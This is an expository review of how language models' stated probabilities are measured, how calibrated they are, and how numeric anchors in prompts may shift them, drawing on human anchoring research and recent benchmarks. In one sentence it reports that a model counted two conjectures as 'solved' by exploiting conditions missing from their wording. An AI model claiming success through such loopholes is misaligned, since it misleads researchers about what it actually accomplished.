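# Numeric anchoring and calibration in language models' stated probabilities

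## What a stated probability is and what can move it

When asked how likely something is, a language model usually answers with a number. Numeric anchoring is the tendency of this estimate to be close to a number that came just before it, whether or not that earlier number is relevant to the question. Psychologists described the effect in people decades before anyone tested a language model for it. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true.

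Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain bill will become law this year, and the prompt (the text the model receives) contains only that question. The model writes "60%". That figure is a stated probability, which is the probability a model writes in its answer. It is also the baseline for measuring any later shift, because the prompt contained no other number, no opinion and no pressure.

Now the user mentions that a roulette wheel has just landed on 15, then asks the same question. The 15 is an anchor, a number in the prompt that a later estimate may move toward. It is an irrelevant anchor because the spin carries no information about the bill. An expert's estimate of 15% would be an informative anchor, and a model might be right to move toward it.

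A user might instead write, "Will the bill pass? Answer only yes or no." This is a forced choice, which allows only the listed answers and leaves no room to qualify or decline. A "yes" here is not a stated probability, though it is easily mistaken for a high one.

Finally the user writes "I'd say 90%, do you agree?" The 90 can act as an anchor, as any number can, but it is also an opinion that the user may want the model to repeat. User pressure is anything the user says that pushes the model toward an answer without adding evidence, such as an opinion, a challenge, repetition or a demand for a particular value. If this user knows the legislature well, the opinion is partly evidence, and Bayes' rule would allow some movement toward it. If the model then writes "80%", we can't tell from that reply alone how much of the shift came from the number, how much from pressure to agree and how much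 from a fair update.

### Stated probability and token probability

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Before each one, it computes a probability, called a token probability, for every token that could come next. On the plain version of the question, a model might put 0.4 on "60", 0.25 on "65" and the rest on other numbers. The 0.4 is the chance that the model will write "60", not the chance that the bill passes.

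When a model faces a forced choice, researchers often read the token probability of "yes" as its degree of belief, though this may not equal the percentage the same model would write. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers and treats these two as separate methods. In one, researchers ask the model to state how certain it is. In the other, they ask it whether an answer is true and take the normalised probability of the token "True". *I-CALM* (2026) found that self-reported and token-based confidence were comparably calibrated in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on a set of factual questions. That result covers only one model and one kind of question, and two methods can be equally well calibrated over a whole set while giving different numbers on individual items.

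Token probabilities can also reveal a shift that doesn't appear in the written answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) scored all 101 strings from "0%" to "100%" as possible continuations of a prompt, rescaled the scores to sum to one and used them to compute a weighted average of the percentages. An anchor could move that average from 58 to 61 while the model's most likely answer stayed at "60". *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also tests for anchoring using the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of answers. Both papers measure changes in token probabilities for questions about quantities, not the chance of an event, so they don't establish whether stated probabilities of events shift in the same way.

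### Calibration and robustness

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a model gives a 70% probability are true. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single 60% probability that the bill will pass can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the bill will either pass or fail. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, need many cases for the same reason.

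Xia and colleagues call a confidence estimate robust if prompts with the same meaning produce values that differ by no more than a small tolerance. This definition does not involve outcomes, so a researcher can test robustness without knowing any correct answers.

A model can be well calibrated without being resistant to anchoring, or the reverse. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on plain prompts but adds ten points whenever the prompt contains a high number. It then assigns 80% to claims it would otherwise have given 70%, and still only 70% of them are true. A calibration test on plain prompts would not detect this error. A second model might state 90% for every claim, regardless of the wording or the user's opinion, and be right half the time. Anchors would not change its stated probabilities, but those probabilities would be forty points too high.

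A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that an estimator can be well calibrated without using any information about the particular answer it is scoring. They generated ten answers to each of 100,000 simulated questions, with difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, and tested several artificial estimators. One always returned 0.5, the overall average probability of a right answer. Its calibration error was zero, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Another returned each question's true probability of being answered correctly, regardless of which answer it was scoring, and had a calibration error of only 0.01.

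On real models, the same researchers found that most methods gave steady results across reworded prompts and equivalent answers but did poorly at distinguishing answers that differed in meaning. Steadiness alone is therefore of little value, because a stated probability should stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't matter and move when evidence arrives. These tests also varied only the prompt's wording and did not plant numbers in it, so a model could pass them and still shift its stated probability toward an anchor.

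### Why shifts need log-odds

Percentage points are a misleading unit for shifts near 0% or 100%. The usual alternative is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability and ln the natural logarithm. The log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 at 30% and 0 at 50%, so a move from 30% to 50% is a shift of 0.85. They are 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%, so a move from 95% to 99% is a shift of 1.65, nearly twice as large even though it covers four percentage points instead of twenty.

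Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so the same evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. Raising a probability from 30% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 5.2. Evidence that moves a claim from 30% to 50% would move a claim at 95% only to about 97.8%.

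Zero and 100% have no finite log-odds, so an experimenter whose model writes "100%" has to trim the value to something like 99% or 99.9%, and the choice changes the measured shift. Rounding also has a larger effect near the extremes. Moving from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70 in log-odds, not much smaller than the step from 30% to 50%. It is safer to report shifts in both percentage points and log-odds.

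### The wheel of fortune

The best-known human experiment on anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

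The quantity in that experiment was a percentage but not a probability. Tversky and Kahneman also applied anchoring to probabilities, using bets studied by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel. Most people preferred betting on seven red draws in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles (probability 0.48) to betting on one red draw from a bag with 50% red marbles (probability 0.50). The anchoring explanation is that they start from 90% and adjust down too little.

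In the wheel experiment, participants had to compare the random number with the answer. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested whether seeing a number is enough to shift an estimate. In their first study, students drew a slip of paper bearing the number 1,930, and some compared it only with the number of physicians in the local phone book. This still raised their later estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations (159 at the time), but only among students who knew little about the subject. A second study disguised the anchor as an identification number and found that its effect grew with the attention the task demanded. The effect was small when participants checked the colour of the ink and large when they compared the number with the quantity they were estimating. In a third study, copying five pages of numbers raised estimates,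 but copying one page did not.

In these studies, exposure to a number was enough to shift estimates when participants paid enough attention to it and knew little about the subject. Neither a prize for accuracy nor explicit warnings about anchoring removed the effect. In the identification-number study, 79% of the anchored participants reported no influence, yet their mean estimate was 322, against 221 in the control group. Later evidence that mere exposure causes anchoring is weaker. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the forum LessWrong, and its discussion cover a 2008 report of anchoring by numbers that were merely present in the surroundings, and a much larger replication of one of its studies that found no effect.

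### Two explanations, both in trouble

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move toward a plausible value and stop too soon. They demonstrated this without supplying an anchor. Students with five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably each group worked out the first few steps and adjusted from there.

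The main alternative explanation is selective retrieval, the idea that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, illustrate it with a bus trip. A low price makes people think of hard seats and diesel fumes, while a high price makes them think of a luxury coach with reclining seats. If this explanation is right, asking people to think of ways the item differs from the anchor should weaken anchoring, while asking for similarities should have no effect because people already think of those. Chapman and Johnson found this pattern in their experiments.

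Neither insufficient adjustment nor selective retrieval has held up well as an account of anchoring. If people adjust step by step, less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. Their study of river lengths produced strong anchoring, with estimates about 1,567 km longer under high anchors than under low ones, so a lack of anchoring does not explain the null result. The test is weaker because participants under the time limit did not report feeling more hurried, although they answered in roughly half the time. Röseler and colleagues also regard selective retrieval as already falsified. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records a failed 2019 attempt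 to reproduce a key result for that theory.

### Replications with plainly random anchors

The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments on about 5,000 people, replicated ordinary anchoring in estimates such as the population of Chicago. *Ok Google*, a study of voice assistants as research tools, also cites that replication as a success. But the forum review points out that Many Labs truthfully told participants whether the answer lay above or below the anchor, which made the anchor informative.

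Plainly random anchors have had less consistent effects. In a well-known 2003 experiment, 55 business students would pay more for wine and other goods if the last two digits of their social security number were high. A 2012 experiment that instead rolled dice in front of 79 students found no effect, and neither did a 2020 experiment with dice and a bottle of wine. The difference doesn't seem to arise because participants take a social security number for a hint. About a third of those whom Chapman and Johnson asked did take it for one, but according to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, the anchor's correlation with their answers was four times weaker than among everyone else, when that explanation predicts it would be stronger.

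Other evidence supports anchoring. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* pooled earlier data with new replications and concluded that the effect is generally robust and that differences in procedure do not explain the conflicting results. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a randomized trial, a wheel that landed on 8 or 2 moved people's ratings of a hypothetical patient's pain. The dice experiments that failed to find an effect measured the prices people put on goods, so they do not directly test factual estimates, let alone probabilities.

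### Similar behaviour, unknown cause

Psychologists have not settled why people anchor, so saying that a model "anchors like a human" does not identify a mechanism. Researchers who study models tend to avoid claiming that the mechanism is shared. Valencia-Clavijo found mostly positive shifts in six small open models but says that this does not imply human cognitive mechanisms. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares models with people without assuming the same underlying process.

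Even when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, its behaviour can differ. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, using the anchoring index (the gap between answers under high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors). The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, where the model roughly repeated the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's median answers give an index of 20/55, or 0.36. People with partial knowledge rely partly on the anchor, but this model showed no such intermediate effect.

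Memory is another possible cause. The question about African countries is so famous that a model's training text may have included the experiment and its results. Valencia-Clavijo therefore kept the question only as a control and left it out of the overall rankings.

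## Taking a baseline and scoring its calibration

If a model saw the answer to a question in training, it mostly reports what it recalls, which can spoil a baseline as easily as an anchoring test. The researcher therefore needs questions whose answers can be checked but that the model has not seen.

### Building the question set

Forecasting questions avoid this problem because the events happen after the model's training data ends. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. All resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models in the study. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, wrote or collected 287 yes-or-no questions as they would have stood on 1 July 2026. One asks whether the first estimate of British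 economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A fixed rule sets such thresholds from earlier figures, so the outcome can't influence the wording.

A model's official training cutoff is only a weak guarantee that it hasn't seen later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Biden met Xi that year, and it reported no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October, but leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first question is an easy precaution. Wang and colleagues also checked whether models already knew the outcomes by running every model without search tools. The best one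 did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so none appeared to have memorized the outcomes.

The way researchers select old questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who sees it in a set of questions resolved by 2025 can deduce "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the outcome. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one set built this way, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right.

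Search tools introduce further leaks, such as old pages with updated text. In an anchoring study, they can also contaminate the baseline, because a page may quote a betting price for the same event, which is an informative anchor. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to hide these prices, but the simplest baseline uses no search.

Factual claims can be scored immediately, but the researcher must keep them out of training data and set them at the right difficulty. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private. Some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and others ask for facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave small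 models trivia questions and large models a harder set, because large models already answer most of the trivia correctly. A model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors to show whether the answers it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A single stated probability can be shown to be wrong only when the correct probability can be computed. For example, the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice is 1/6, so a model that answers "25%" is about eight points too high, whatever the dice show. However, a capable model may simply do the arithmetic, in which case an anchor can have little effect and the problem is a poor test of judgment under uncertainty.

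Any set of forecasts needs cleaning before scoring. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), an OpenAI model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed eight that the model or other mathematicians had solved before it gave its forecasts, three that made no clear true-or-false claim, and two that the model had "solved" by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. Keeping those last two would have raised its successes from 9 to 11.

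### Repeating each question

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "55%" once and "70%" the next time. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Each repeat of the prompt needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer the model can still see acts as an anchor.

Suppose five fresh runs give 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The mean is 62% and the standard deviation is 5.7 points. If a single run with an anchor then gives 67%, the difference from the mean is within ordinary variation. The standard error of the baseline mean is 5.7/√5, or about 2.5 points, and would fall to about 1.3 with twenty runs. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeats agree, but only because the model always takes the most likely token. A tiny change in the prompt can then make the answer jump from 60% to 65%.

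In *ConfidenceBench*, each model answered every question three times at temperature 1.0. Wang and colleagues asked each question once per condition and resampled the questions to see how much their comparisons depended on which questions were used. A study of shifts needs both repeats and resampling, because repeats measure variation within a question and resampling measures variation between questions. In multiple-choice questions, the position of an option also affects whether the model picks it, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran GPT-4o twenty times per question with the options reshuffled.

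The researcher also has to decide in advance how to handle replies that contain no usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts these replies as a failure separate from poor calibration. *ConfidenceBench* scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would make a model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is.

### Scoring the answers

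Suppose a model gives 80% to each of ten claims, and six turn out to be true. With p for each stated probability and y for its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), the formula for the Brier score is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each true claim contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false claim contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The sum is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.8, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.28. If the model had stated 60% each time, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. Stating 50% each time, which favors neither true nor false, would have scored 0.25, so 80% was the worst of the three on these claims.

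If a claim is true with probability q and the model states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the model gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. In the example, 0.04 of the 0.28 comes from stating 80% instead of 60%. The other 0.24 would remain whatever single probability the model stated for all ten claims.

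The logarithmic score is also strictly proper:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower logarithmic scores are also better. The ten claims score 0.78 at 80% and 0.67 at 60%. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. A false claim at 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.61 to the logarithmic sum, and one at 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite. Such answers need trimming, as they do for log-odds.

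A reliability diagram shows where the errors lie. The researcher sorts the stated probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the mean stated probability in each bin against the share of claims that were true. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, p̄_b is their mean stated probability, and ȳ_b is the share that were true. The ten claims at 80% have an ECE of 0.20, which would be zero if the model had stated 60% for each.

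Binning can hide errors. Suppose a model states a probability of 71% for each of 100 claims, of which 91 are true, and 79% for each of another 100, of which 59 are true. A bin from 70% to 80% has a mean stated probability of 75% and a true share of 75%, so its calibration error is zero. Splitting the bin at 75% raises the ECE to 0.20.

Binning can also create errors. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations never cancel across bins. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to ten independent claims, the share that turn out true will differ from 70% by 11 points on average. An ECE from a small question set is therefore too high. Comparing two ECEs means little unless the question sets have similar sizes and similar distributions of stated probabilities.

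A model that always states the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, exposes a different weakness. In Nel's sample, 40% of the questions resolved "yes". A model that wrote "40%" for all of them would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing any event from any other, like the constant estimator in Xia and colleagues' simulation. Its Brier score would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the Brier skill score uses this as its zero point:

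Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score/[ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

where ȳ is the base rate. A negative value means that the model did worse than the constant. The correction matters because a rare event makes everyone look good. If only 10% of questions resolve "yes", the constant answer already scores 0.09. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3, but warns that scores from question sets of different difficulty are not directly comparable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each model with the base rate and compares two models only on questions that both answered.

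The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 0.5 for the constant model and 1 when every true claim has a higher probability than every false one.

### Other ways to get a number

Asking a model for a percentage takes one reply, works on any model and gives the stated probability directly. The other methods need more replies or access to the model's internals, and they measure something slightly different.

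Averaging repeated percentages reduces noise but can't remove a bias that all the repeats share. To measure self-consistency, the researcher instead asks the question itself several times, without requesting a percentage, and takes the share of replies that agree. Seven "yes" answers out of ten give 70%, but a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets 100%.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured a model's confidence in an answer by the token probability it gave the option "True". A model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated. Models trained further on human feedback looked very poorly calibrated until the researchers flattened their probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that the percentages ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated were typically better calibrated than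 their token probabilities, often with half the ECE. According to the *ConfidenceBench* team's summary, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to do better.

Later work found a weakness in simply asking a model for its confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, rescaled token probabilities on a separate set of questions, then compared them with stated confidence in four models. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated on a 0–100 scale. This is compatible with the result of Tian and colleagues, who measured calibration, because Kumaran measured how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration depends on the level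 of the probabilities, which rescaling can correct. But many commercial models give no access to token probabilities, so asking is often the only choice.

Token probabilities work less well for estimating the chance of an event. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" describe the same outcome, but the model splits probability between them based on how people phrase things. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat reasoned correctly about problems with a computable probability, but their token probabilities did not match the theoretical distributions. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested estimates for eighty networks of linked variables with known probabilities. Estimates taken from token probabilities did worse than random numbers, while asking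 for the probabilities directly gave informative estimates.

DiNCo (distractor-normalized coherence), the method of Wang and Stengel-Eskin, starts from the observation that models often accept claims about unfamiliar subjects because the claim is in the prompt. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to his being born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to 1990. Both can't be right. DiNCo has the model generate rival answers, collects its confidence in each one separately, and divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

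normalised confidence = f(c₀)/max[1, f(c₀) + Σ w(c)f(c)]

Here f(c₀) is the confidence in the original claim, f(c) is the confidence in a rival, and w(c) is a weight between 0 and 1. With only the two birth years and full weight on the rival, the total is 1.2 and the confidence in each year falls to 50%. The max stops the formula from raising a confidence when the rivals' confidences add up to little. A small separate language model sets the weights, giving less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the original claim. In a test on trivia questions, removing the weights raised the ECE of the normalised confidence from 0.171 to 0.358. DiNCo then averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency.

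The separate conversations are essential because a model that sees all the rivals at once can use arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100%, which would hide the inconsistency. The same check works for forecasts. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of failing, normalising turns the 70% into 58%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the methods on GPT-4.1 with SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

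| Method | What it requires | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when the model checks its answer | One extra reply, token probabilities | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| Stated percentages for ten guesses | One longer reply | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 |
| Token probability of the answer | No extra reply, token probabilities | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.800 |
| Self-consistency | Ten answers | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
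| DiNCo without token probabilities | Five answers, five rivals to check | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |
| DiNCo | Same, plus token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |

The full DiNCo method greatly improves calibration with a modest increase in computation. On one open model it used 32% more computation than self-consistency, which did not match it even with 100 samples. Without token probabilities, DiNCo still lowers the ECE, but its Brier score only equals that of self-consistency and its AUC is much lower. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, DiNCo had an ECE of 0.177, worse than the 0.104 obtained by the simpler method of using the answer's token probability.

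An anchoring study should use the raw percentage as its baseline because that is the number a user would read, while DiNCo's output is a corrected estimate. Comparing the two can show how much of the raw percentage comes merely from the claim's presence in the prompt.

### How well calibrated recent models are

On forecasts, the best current models are close to calibrated but not very informative. Wang and colleagues gave models a search tool limited to material from before 1 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110 with almost the same accuracy. With only 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE near Astra's by chance. Astra's Brier score was about 0.173, only 31% better than always forecasting 50%. On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant forecast, both with and without search.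 Search improved accuracy for all eight models that used it and calibration for seven. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the six best models scored about as well as the market price.

Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the Kalshi questions and a Brier skill score of 0.057, barely better than always forecasting the base rate. A perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of 300 forecasts would have averaged an ECE of about 0.06. The other four models look far worse, with GPT-5.2 at 0.395, but confusion over what the percentage meant probably explains much of this. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once. If its figures had been probabilities of "yes", and its answers had followed them, it would have been right about 40% of the time, the share of questions that resolved "yes". But its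 written answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and stated high confidence in that "no", which the scoring treated as a high probability of "yes".

Nel's figures for confidence in the chosen answer avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence against 65.3% accuracy, and Opus 4.5 averaged 73.8% against 69.3%. All five models were overconfident by this measure, by 4 to 16 points. A researcher can catch the problem early by checking that the written answer and the percentage fall on the same side of 50%.

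Scores vary more between models on factual questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, scored 0.367. On the nearly unknowable questions, the stronger models were instead underconfident, stating 25% though they guessed right more often than that.

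High figures remain the least reliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look up answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. On the 123 such answers in the plain condition, its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but its accuracy was 83%. The conjecture study found a larger gap on much harder problems. The model picked problems it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, and it solved about one in ten. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was better calibrated when filling gaps in proofs. Its overall ECE was 0.12, but its error at the highest confidence level was only 0.008.

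Small models often give no usable baseline. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A high anchor can barely raise such a figure, so finding no effect would not show that the model resists anchoring. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* likewise found average confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

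The most favourable result comes from an easier task. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI system succeeds at cybersecurity tasks, using the success rates of other systems, and had ECEs between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The models were estimating known rates with closely related numbers in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about their calibration when they forecast single events from the question alone.

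### Whether models act on the number

A stated probability could be well calibrated and still have no connection to what the model does next. Kumaran and colleagues found that in four models that could decline to answer, stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. When they added an internal activity pattern associated with high confidence to Gemma 3 27B, the model declined less often. Adding the opposite pattern made it decline more.

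Kumaran's later study suggests that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, not just the chance that the answer is right, so a rise in confidence need not mean that the model has better evidence. Models answered a question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUC difference of 0.20. The difference was only 0.018 for rescaled token probabilities.

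A model that acts on its stated confidence should also take the penalty for errors into account. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and found that models declined at nearly the same rate throughout. At high penalties, they lost far more points than they would have if they had followed their stated confidence.

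Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report much closer agreement in the most capable models. They gave each model 16 requests about each of 500 cases on kidney disease, a hidden-role game and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, and others for a decision, a bet at given odds or a choice under given costs. They inferred a single number for each case from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. In capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of the inferred number. Weaker models followed that number only loosely. The results may differ from the penalty study's because of the models or the tasks. Smolin and Wilder asked for decisions about an uncertain fact, while the penalty study asked models to withhold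 their own answers.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that a researcher can add to any baseline. The researcher collects a stated probability and a decision from the model for each case, then predicts the outcomes twice, once from the probability alone and once from both. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

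## Choosing the answer format: single numbers, scales and forced choices

A baseline is valid only for the answer format used to measure it. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing when it writes a bare number and 70% when it reasons first. A study that used bare numbers for its baseline and reasoning for its anchored prompts would report the ten-point difference between formats as an anchoring effect.

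The prompt can change the token probability of an answer even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers that five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to factual questions, then measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 when only the question came before the answer, and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The AUC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined which method looked better. Most of the change came from the instruction, and asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence was enough to eliminate the advantage of stated confidence. Comparisons of stated and token probabilities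 therefore need to report the exact prompt used for each.

### What a forced "yes" shows

A forced "yes" shows at most that the model's probability is above some threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that would have stated 51% and one that would have stated 99% both write "yes". Given ten claims that each have a 55% chance of being true, a well-calibrated model would answer "yes" to all ten, and four or five would typically be false. A reader who took those answers as near-certainties would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident.

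The threshold also distorts an anchoring test. An anchor that moves a model from 49% to 51% changes its answer from "no" to "yes", but a much larger shift from 55% to 90% doesn't change the answer at all. The number of flipped answers therefore depends on how many questions lie near the threshold as well as how strong the anchor is.

The token probability of "yes" is a finer measure, but it can be very far from the probability of the event. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, using prompts whose numbers determine the correct probabilities. In one, someone blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model supplies its colour. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its token probability on "red", although the correct figure is just over 50%.

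The study tested twelve models on about 200,000 problems, which included stories (lightning strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars) and random draws from a range of whole numbers as well as the marble problems. Lovering and colleagues scored each model by the distance between its token probabilities and the correct ones. With two options, this distance is √2 times the error in either probability, so GPT-4o's score of 0.40 on the marble problems means an average error of about 28 percentage points. A fixed rule that gives 70% to whichever colour has more marbles scored 0.15, or about 11 points, which was better than every model. On the stories, no model did better than the cruder rule of giving 100% to the more numerous option.

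Part of this result comes from reasonable guessing. If a model must name one colour, its best guess is the more numerous one, even if the difference is a single marble. When a model always answers this way, its token probability is a poor measure of the event's probability.

Choosing by word order can't be justified in the same way. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, regardless of how many marbles there were of each colour. When white came first, it chose the colour with more marbles in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3.1 8B instead tended to choose the second option. The extreme probabilities seem to come largely from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuned models chose one of the listed words much more reliably than untuned versions, nearly always doing so, but they put too much probability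 on a single word.

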